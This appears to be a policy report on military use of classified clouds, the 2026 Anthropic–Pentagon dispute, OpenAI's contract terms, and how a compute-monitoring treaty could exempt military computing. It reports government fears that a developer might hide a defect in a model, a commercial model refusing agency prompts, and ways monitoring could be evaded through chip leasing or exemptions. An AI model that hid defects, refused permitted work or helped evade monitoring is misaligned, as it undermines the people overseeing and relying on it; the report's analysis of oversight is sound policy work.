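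The government's rules require dedicated infrastructure but not a remote site. Microsoft's classified clouds have their own data centers and fiber, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021), but a data center that is separate in this sense can still stand next to a commercial one. JWCC lets a company put the two at the same place, and Google's air-gapped cloud can run in Google's own data centers. The public record does not confirm a campus where a classified region and a commercial region share a substation. If two regions did share one, an analyst who measured the campus's electricity use from outside would get a single total for both.

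Only one press report suggests that AI hardware may have moved from commercial to classified use. Manson wrote that Microsoft's 18 months of work on the Top Secret GPT-4 service included "overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa". Microsoft may have converted part of that machine into classified hardware, or it may have used the machine to adapt and test the model before sending the finished version across the air gap, in which case no chips moved to classified use. The report gives too little detail to tell which happened, and it does not identify the machine's earlier customers.

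### More capacity and more users

Amazon plans the largest known expansion of this infrastructure. In November 2025 it said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. How many chips this could power depends on the type of chip and how much electricity goes to cooling and other equipment.

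The plan covers Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, its unclassified cloud for government work. Amazon's announcement does not divide the 1.3 gigawatts among them. The classified regions would gain 130 megawatts if they received a tenth of it, or more than a gigawatt if they received four-fifths. Amazon also lists health research, energy and drug discovery among the intended uses, and much of that work could run in GovCloud, so it would be a mistake to count the whole plan as military computing. Little of the new capacity was probably running by late 2026, because Amazon intended to break ground that year and large data centers usually take more than a year to build. In mid-2026 Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public-sector business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal".

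Access to classified clouds has expanded faster than companies have built data centers for them. On June 30, 2026, Amazon launched AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, a classified service for defense contractors, who previously had to buy and maintain their own computers for classified work. Amazon says the service has IL6 authorization and is available in Secret-East. Research institutions that work under the government's industrial security program are also eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees how contractors protect secrets, must approve each organization. A private line then connects the organization's existing secure rooms to the cloud. Amazon expects setting up a new environment to take days instead of months.

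The contractors use the same infrastructure as the Pentagon but in what Amazon calls their own "physically and logically isolated environment". Physical isolation suggests that they have their own servers, which would let Amazon count their chips separately from the government's. Amazon's intended uses include training models on sensitive operational data. A contractor could train such a model for a weapon the Pentagon has ordered or for a product the contractor hopes to sell later, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

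Oracle announced a similar service in March 2026 that also lets several contractors work together on one classified program. The service was then still undergoing security tests, and Oracle (2026) expected authorization for Secret work by the summer and for Top Secret work later. The announcement alone therefore does not show that the service is running.

Smaller companies often lack a secure room (SCIF) from which to connect. AWS and Westway rent out rooms already connected to Amazon's Top Secret cloud in Herndon and Chantilly, Virginia; St. Louis; and Aurora, Colorado. According to AWS, this route takes weeks, while the traditional process can take over three years. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the War Department announced about 50 mobile SCIFs in September 2026 for much the same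 purpose. These rooms mostly add users, since the large AI clusters stay elsewhere. But more users make it harder to infer a region's purpose from its customers' names.

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest AI developers, also wants to bring its commercial cloud into classified facilities. On July 30, 2026, it announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos to serve the intelligence agencies and the War Department. CoreWeave would supply the computing platform, built with the technology it uses for its most advanced commercial work, and Leidos would help with accreditation and adapt the system to each agency's needs. They plan to offer training and fine-tuning as well as inference. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, argued that CoreWeave's obstacle was clearance rather than a shortage of chips, which would explain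 why it needs Leidos.

Constantin also wrote that CoreWeave "will place" its platform inside SCIFs, but CoreWeave (2026) said only that it "plans to offer" its cloud in accredited data centers. The announcement gives no site, size or opening date, and makes the amount of computing depend on the agencies' needs and federal funding.

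## Which frontier models run on classified networks, and on what terms

Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the main frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In February the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and by October the Pentagon had moved its work to models from OpenAI, xAI and possibly others. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and journalists sued separately to obtain the contracts. The documents from these lawsuits are the best public evidence of what a developer can see and change once its model is on a classified network.

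### From GPT-4 to Claude

In November 2024, six months after Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud, Amazon and Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software for the military, began offering Anthropic's Claude to defense and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accessed the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One was Palantir's Maven system, which the military used to analyze intelligence data, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

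Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified material, which its commercial models may refuse to handle, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic also gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave commercial customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

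Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". It is unclear how his statement fits with Microsoft's GPT-4 service. Intelligence agencies may have been that service's main users, or Michael may have been thinking only of systems like Maven.

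In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed two-year agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok. Each company could receive up to $200 million to build prototypes. Anthropic's Claude was already on classified networks through Palantir. The other three companies needed further agreements to put their models there, which they reached in 2026.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

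The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an unclassified product. The Pentagon asked for a contract letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

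On surveillance, Anthropic objected that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in new ways that lawmakers did not have in mind, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It objected to Claude's use in autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers if it wanted to.

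The Pentagon held that the elected government, not a supplier, decides what the military may do within the law. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He complained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Officers in the middle of an operation might not have time for that. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

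The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less about what the military would do than about who should decide. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The Pentagon would therefore have seen Anthropic's clause mostly as giving a company a say in what the law allows, while Anthropic wanted the clause because it thought the law might allow too much.

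On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

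### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On August 27, 2026, the District Court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and that the first law covers covert sabotage, not an open contract dispute. It also doubted that the Pentagon really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" to Amodei about a new contract.

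On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the second law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

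The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, despite the ruling in California. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would agree. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on classified networks, because the company accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

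### The models that replaced Claude

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Google and xAI soon reached agreements too. The eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that the agreements allow "lawful operational use". Michael said the group included suppliers of "open source" models, presumably Nvidia and Reflection.

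The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions about which of the eight already had authorization, so the May list shows only which companies may supply AI, not which models were running. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all the work on Maven. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, so OpenAI's and xAI's models were almost certainly running on Maven by then. He did not say whether the 90 percent was a share of systems, users or computing, and these could differ widely.

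On October 5, about a month after the 180 days ran out, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The intelligence agencies may be an exception. According to April press reports cited by the District Court, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. It is unclear whether the NSA put it on a classified network or still uses it. OpenAI's agreement does not cover the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement. A list of the Pentagon's suppliers is therefore a poor guide to which models its intelligence agencies use.

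| Supplier | Position on the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2026 | Public information on terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In use on Maven by September | "All lawful purposes", with limits that OpenAI has published in part |
| SpaceX (xAI) | In use on Maven by September | "Lawful operational use" |
| Google | Has an agreement, but use unconfirmed | "Lawful operational use" |
| Nvidia and Reflection | Have agreements, but use unconfirmed | "Lawful operational use" |
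| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Run classified clouds, and may supply models too | "Lawful operational use" |
| Anthropic | Out of use by October, perhaps except at intelligence agencies | Barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

### What the contract papers show

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government had blacked out large parts of them. The article describes the July 2025 agreements with all four developers and later amendments. Of the contracts it covers, only OpenAI's includes deployment on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

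The July 2025 agreements cover prototypes for uses that range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Under the agreements, the Pentagon can give the companies test data for military tasks and briefings on its missions and threats. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what future ones may do, run training sessions, and take part in simulated crises. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

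This exchange could affect commercial models too. If a developer learns from a military test that its model reads satellite images badly, it may fix the problem in its next general-purpose model, which banks and hospitals will also use. The agreements permit this kind of feedback, but the released pages do not show whether any company has changed a commercial model because of it.

OpenAI's amendment of February 27 adds company engineers who will help government staff install and use its system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US military operations. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they also don't include the companies' contracts for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that the two companies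 have no oversight.

The most disputed page concerns how often a model may refuse a request. It comes from a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, and it defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives the document's history:

- A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, shows that they agreed to some version of P00003 that day.
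- The government released the disputed page in response to a request for final contracts only, and did not mark it as a draft.
- A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.
- Days afterward, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.
- OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the wording, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that it had never agreed to such language.

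The page is therefore a genuine Pentagon document, and even OpenAI accepts that the Pentagon asked for the wording. It is probably a draft, since both parties now say so. Only the signed version of P00003 could show for certain, and the government had not released it when The Intercept published its report. The Pentagon's denial was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered only "active" contracts. The February 27 amendment has the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out the text below it.

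A low refusal rate would not be surprising, since Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to accept material that its commercial models might refuse. A military model can behave quite differently from the commercial model it came from, so inspectors who tested only the public version could misjudge what the classified one will do.

### Who holds a deployed model, and who can see its use

After Anthropic handed Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the deployed model, or read the prompts. It could not patch the model like ordinary software, so it had to train a new version to replace it, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before approving. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or check whether the military was obeying them.

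Most of this comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, whose company had a strong interest in showing the court that it could not interfere. But the government did not rebut it, and gradually abandoned its own contrary claim. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. His next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a defect in a new version before delivering it.

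A developer may know little about how the military uses its model. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a US airstrike that, according to The Intercept, killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

OpenAI says it has kept more control. It published its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28 and added to them on March 2. The table compares these terms with the arrangements for Claude.

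| Question | Claude, until its removal | OpenAI's models, by its published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | On platforms that Anthropic's partners run | In a cloud, and not on portable devices or weapons |
| Who can change the model? | Anthropic, by supplying a new version that the government must approve | Not stated, but probably similar |
| Who runs the safety software? | The host; it scores prompts for risk but cannot block them | OpenAI, which can also update it |
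| Can the developer see how the military uses the model? | No, and it cannot see the risk scores either | Partly, through its safety software and cleared staff |
| What can the developer do about a violation? | Rely on the contract | Possibly block the request, or end the contract |

OpenAI says these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that the military respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It is hard to judge how well this works because OpenAI published the terms the day after it reached the agreement, so they describe only what it planned to do. The government blacked out the section of the contract that might confirm those terms.

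Even if everything works as OpenAI intended, only its cleared staff would see classified prompts. An engineer who noticed a violation could report it to the government or to a cleared colleague, but could not describe it to a manager who lacks clearance. OpenAI as a company might therefore know little more than Anthropic did. Its cleared staff also have access only with the government's permission, and the government can withdraw their clearances.

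The contract's wording gives OpenAI less protection than its summary suggests. The military may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it depends on policy that the Pentagon itself writes. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. That is plausible for weapons, because the contract cites a Pentagon directive by its date, January 25, 2023. It is less clear for surveillance, because the original clause cites "applicable DoD directives" without dates. The wording added in March is firmer, since it directly prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from companies.

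OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on board. But a drone with a radio link could in principle receive its orders from a model in a distant data center. Cloud-only deployment makes such a weapon slower and easier to jam, and gives OpenAI a chance to notice it, but does not rule it out, so the contract still needs to prohibit it.

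The terms for Google and xAI are mostly unknown. They may differ from OpenAI's, even though OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Developers of open models would probably have the least control. Anyone who has the weights can copy and fine-tune them, so the Pentagon would not need to tell Nvidia or Reflection which version it was running or what it had changed.

A model's weights sit on the host's servers, but the host can store them so that customers can use the model without being able to copy or alter it. Public sources don't show whether the Pentagon could have fine-tuned Claude by itself, or what happened to Claude's weights after the military stopped using them. An unused copy takes up little space, and Anthropic could not check from outside whether anyone had deleted it.

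A developer could therefore answer only some of an inspector's questions. Anthropic could report which versions of Claude it delivered, when, to whom, and how much computing it had used to train them. It could not report how many classified chips ran Claude or what those chips did, but the host and the government have that information. The risk scores on Claude Gov's prompts are one example of a record that already exists on the classified network, although Anthropic designed the scoring to detect misuse, not to separate military from commercial work.

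### The commercial and classified parts of a military model's life

Labs first train military versions of frontier models in the same commercial data centers as the public versions, so most of the computing used to make them happens before the models move to air-gapped classified networks.

| Stage | Where it probably happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general data | Commercial | Inference from the use of commercial model families |
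| Further training for national security users | Mostly commercial | Anthropic could influence its models only before deployment |
| The developer's own tests | Mostly commercial | Inference |
| Tests by the cloud company and the government | Probably both | The court record describes the tests but not where they take place |
| Answering users' questions | Classified | Statements by the companies and the Pentagon |
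| Tuning on secret data, if any | Classified | Secrecy rules |

Pretraining is the first and normally the largest part of training. No public source describes a frontier developer pretraining a model inside a classified region. Developers would have little reason to, since they need the same model for their commercial customers and can send a finished copy across the air gap.

The government's worry about a sabotaged version of Claude also suggests that the commercial stage is the best time to examine a military model. At that stage the developer still has the model, its training records are in one place, and the uncleared experts who know it best can work on it. Those experts lose access once the model crosses the air gap.

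The split between military and commercial computing depends mainly on how much the military uses the finished model. Suppose 100,000 analysts each ask the 100-billion-parameter model from the background section for 50 answers a day, at 1,000 tokens per answer. That takes about 10^21 FLOP a day, which a little over 100 H100s could supply at 10 percent of their top speed. At that rate, the analysts would take about 25 years to use as much computation as the training run did. An agreement that monitored only commercial computing would then cover nearly all the computation in the model's life.

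If the analysts used AI agents, which work through long tasks and can generate a hundred times as much text, they would need about 12,000 H100s and would use as much computing in 90 days as the training run did. A classified region could therefore need thousands of AI chips just to serve its users, so its size alone would not show whether anyone was training a model there.

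## Defining which computing is exempt

An agreement could exempt computing based on who owns the chips, where the chips are located, what classified information the network is allowed to hold, who the customer is, or what the computation is for. All five criteria would probably lead to the same decision for a government-owned supercomputer that simulates weapons on a military base, but they often lead to different decisions for the classified clouds that the US military rents.

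### Five tests

An *ownership* test would exempt the chips that the armed forces and intelligence agencies own. The state would list those chips by serial number, and inspectors could compare the list with sales records, which takes very little judgment. But Amazon presumably owns the servers in its Top Secret regions, so the test would put some of the most secret computing in the United States under monitoring. The test would also be easy to evade, because an agency could buy the chips in a commercial hall and lease them back to the company.

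A *location* test would exempt everything inside a declared military or classified site. The state would declare the site's coordinates and, if the site shares a campus with a commercial one, which halls are exempt. Inspectors could watch the boundary without learning what happens inside. But a military base may lease land to a commercial data center, and a portable classified server has no fixed boundary. Training can also spread across sites, so several modest exempt sites could matter more together than their individual sizes suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run, and recommends tracking chips over searching for data centers.

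An *accreditation* test would exempt chips on networks that the government has approved for Secret or higher work. It would cover company-owned classified regions, and the declaration would draw on agencies' existing records of each network, its level and its approval date. But the state issues the approvals, so it could accredit a commercial training hall for Secret work and exempt it the same day. The test would also leave out unclassified military computing such as GenAI.mil. The United States and China have no common scale of secrecy, so each would have to accept the other's approvals.

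A *customer* test would exempt whatever computing a military or intelligence agency buys, on any cloud. Companies would declare the customer and the chip-hours sold, which they already record for billing. Contractors are the hard case. If they count as military customers, a frontier developer with a Pentagon contract could claim the exemption for its own training runs. If they don't, the computing an engineer uses to design a missile under contract would be monitored, even though it would be exempt if an officer did the same work.

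A *workload* test would exempt computation that serves a military or intelligence purpose. It fits the reason for an exemption most closely, because commercial work stays monitored wherever it runs. It also requires the most revealing declaration, a description of each job. The test fails for pretraining even if everyone is honest, because when a developer trains one general-purpose model for both banks and the Pentagon, nobody can divide the run's operations between the two purposes.

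The table applies the tests to four cases. In the second, the contractor trains a model for a product it may later sell to anyone.

| Case | Ownership | Location | Accreditation | Customer | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's Top Secret region, rented by an intelligence agency | Monitored | Exempt | Exempt | Rented chips exempt, spare chips monitored | Intelligence work exempt, anything else monitored |
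| A contractor's job in a company's Secret region | Monitored | Exempt | Exempt | Monitored, unless contractors count | Disputed |
| A commercially trained model, copied to a company-run classified network | Monitored throughout | Training monitored, use exempt | Training monitored, use exempt | Training monitored, use exempt | Training disputed, use exempt |
| A military customer on an ordinary commercial cloud | Monitored | Monitored | Monitored | Exempt | Exempt if the work counts as military |

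Defining exempt computing by location or by accreditation gives the same result in all four cases, but the results differ when hardware runs inside a classified building before anyone has approved it, as happened with Microsoft's GPT-4 service in 2024.

Requiring both accreditation and a government customer would work better than any single test. The agency's rented chips in the Top Secret region would be exempt, while the company's spare chips, the contractor's speculative product and the commercial training run would stay monitored. The military would lose the exemption for its work on ordinary commercial clouds. That loss is probably tolerable, since those clouds hold no classified data and monitors could treat the military like any other customer. A contractor's work on a weapon the Pentagon has ordered would still need its own rule, perhaps based on a certificate from the agency that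 placed the order.

### Where current AI laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act defines its military exemption by purpose. *Article 2* excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization is involved. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this wording unchanged.

The EU AI Act's military exemption applies only to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. According to the Act's *Recital 24*, a system that a company markets for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, and the company must comply. An army that uses a civilian system for defense is outside the Act for that use. If someone moves a military system to police work, even temporarily, the Act applies to the new use.

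So the Act applies to the supplier of a system with both kinds of customer, but not to the military's own use of it. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model probably also keeps its duties when an army becomes a customer, because the military exclusion refers only to AI systems, whereas a separate exclusion for scientific research refers to "AI systems or AI models". This is an inference from the wording, and a court might read it differently. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers since August 2, 2026.

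A court might also narrow the exclusion. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points to a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, without private companies. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with that case law because the exclusion also covers private organizations. If the court applied its earlier reasoning to the Act, intelligence work on a company-run cloud could lose the exclusion while the same work on a government machine kept it. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many companies will profit from building a separate system purely for national security, so most suppliers may comply with the Act anyway.

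California's SB 53 (2025) covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", a term that excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". That exemption is one of several that legislators added by amendment, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

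A developer whose model has both commercial and military customers is still subject to the California law. It must manage the risk that the model helps a terrorist build a biological weapon, but it need not plan for the risks of a lawful military operation. The law may also cover a special military version, because developers must publish a report when they give a third party a new or substantially modified frontier model to use, and the Pentagon seems to be a third party. They may redact the report where national security requires it, but must keep the full text for five years.

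Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definitions of catastrophic risk in California, Illinois and New York "virtually identical", so the Illinois and New York laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027, probably reach the same models as California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) limits developers to nongovernmental bodies, which would leave out a federal agency that trained its own model. It also requires annual outside audits, but lets the developer protect national security by making auditors read documents on its premises and take no copies. Federal rules may eventually displace some of these requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that complying with equivalent federal requirements can count as complying with those of Illinois.

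A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The framework would cover a model that a participating developer plans to sell to the public, whether or not the military also wants it. It is less clear whether delivering a special version to the Pentagon counts as a release. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to publish information about the framework.

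These rules all apply to developers, products or uses. They would help a negotiator decide whether OpenAI must report a training run, but not whether a particular data hall is exempt.

### A draft agreement with no military exemption

The most detailed draft that does regulate halls of chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

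| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to fit the training limits. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could do little harm.

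An exemption that seems minor under a high computing threshold can completely defeat a lower one. An exempt region with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would pass the 10^24 limit in about three days, but it would need more than nine months to reach the 10^26 operations at which the California law begins to apply.

The draft lets a technical body grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's head considers safe, but it doesn't list military work. States would have to declare military clusters above the limit like any others, giving the location and number of their chips, and update the register every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and could destroy them only under supervision.

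However, Article VII would let the technical body adapt its methods to each facility's importance for national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", and say this flexibility "helps strike a balance". They still think it necessary to verify that these data centers are not doing dangerous AI work, and they worry that treating sites differently could make the agreement look unfair.

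Other articles make that balance harder to keep. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a state must report all its code and training data, give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An intelligence agency fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model from the background section would cross that threshold at about 17 billion tokens. The draft has safeguards against copying, and its commentary mentions classified data among the things they should protect. Even so, it is hard to imagine the National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart showing intercepted messages to an international body.

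Article VII also requires chips to be switched off if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. Read strictly, this applies to a military site where the lighter checks don't provide that assurance, but the commentary doesn't settle what happens in that case.

Surprise inspections would not settle which computing is exempt either. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, and makes no exception for military bases. But each inspection needs consensus on an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own site, so the two states with the most to hide could exempt their military computing in practice.

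### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

Nuclear agreements offer a precedent for an exemption that a state must declare. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that nuclear institutions are a useful model, partly because even fewer companies supply the hardware for frontier training than supply nuclear equipment.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on their nuclear material. The treaty bans explosive devices but not every military use. A state may, for example, power a submarine with a reactor. Since inspectors can't follow a submarine around, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement of 1972, known as INFCIRC/153, has a procedure for taking such material out of the checks. Paragraph 14 sets out these steps:

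1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity, confirms that it breaks no promise to use the material only peacefully, and undertakes not to make explosives from the material while it is exempt.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on the period or circumstances in which checks will stop.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
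4. Checks resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the timing and reporting of the exemption, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors know how much nuclear material is exempt for use in a submarine without being told how the submarine works.

No state had completed an exemption under this procedure by 2025, but two were negotiating exemptions for submarines. Under its AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, Australia is to receive reactors as sealed, welded units with the fuel already inside, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the program. Its exemption could begin when a unit arrives and end when Australia hands the spent fuel back to inspectors. The fuel is weapons-grade uranium, and critics fear that other states will cite Australia's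 case to exempt similar material with weaker guarantees.

Brazil is a harder case because it enriches uranium itself and plans to make its own submarine fuel. Its exemption, under a similar clause in an agreement it shares with Argentina, could start at the enrichment plant, at the fuel factory or when the fuel enters the reactor. An earlier start leaves more material and equipment unchecked. The wording of paragraph 14 doesn't make clear which point applies, and governments haven't agreed on who should decide. China has argued that all the IAEA's member states should discuss the AUKUS arrangement, while Australia treats it as a matter for itself and the agency.

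A sealed server that only runs a finished AI model resembles Australia's reactor. A military program that trains its own models resembles Brazil's, because the negotiators would have to decide whether the exemption covers only answering questions, or also fine-tuning on secret data, or pretraining as well.

Adapting paragraph 14 to AI would require one large addition, because the rule would have to cover models that leave exempt computing as well as chips. Exempt uranium stays in the reactor until someone removes it, so a rule about the material covers nearly everything that matters. A model produced on an exempt chip, however, can leave on a portable drive while the chip stays where it is. An AI version would also need a way to confirm the state's promise about use, since a chip that runs a military model can later train a commercial one.

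The precedent is also politically limited, because the two states whose consent matters most for AI, the United States and China, have never accepted for their own military material the kind of accounting that paragraph 14 requires of other states. Paragraph 14 binds states without nuclear weapons. As recognized nuclear powers, the United States and China accept IAEA checks only under voluntary agreements. The US agreement excludes facilities with direct national security significance, and China chooses which facilities to offer.

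### Chinese military use of commercial computing

Any exemption the United States obtains for Amazon's classified regions will also be available to China for data centers that Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent run. Before agreeing, American negotiators would want to know how much the People's Liberation Army (PLA) already relies on such companies.

The PLA buys AI from outside the traditional defense industry. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Private companies and universities won contracts alongside the large state-owned defense groups. These notices can identify the buyer, the seller and the product, but usually not the data center that will run it.

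Military researchers have also adapted commercial models. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a Chinese paper, co-written by researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, that described fine-tuning a version of Llama, the American company Meta's downloadable model, to gather and process military intelligence. The paper does not show that the armed forces widely used the adapted model. Researchers who download a model also don't need a commercial cloud to run it.

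In August 2024 Reuters described public tender documents in which Chinese universities and research institutes sought to rent computing abroad from Amazon and its competitors, including access to chips that US rules barred them from buying. These customers were not military units, and renting the chips was legal. But the documents show that a customer in one country can use chips in another, and an exemption based on the customer would have to address that.

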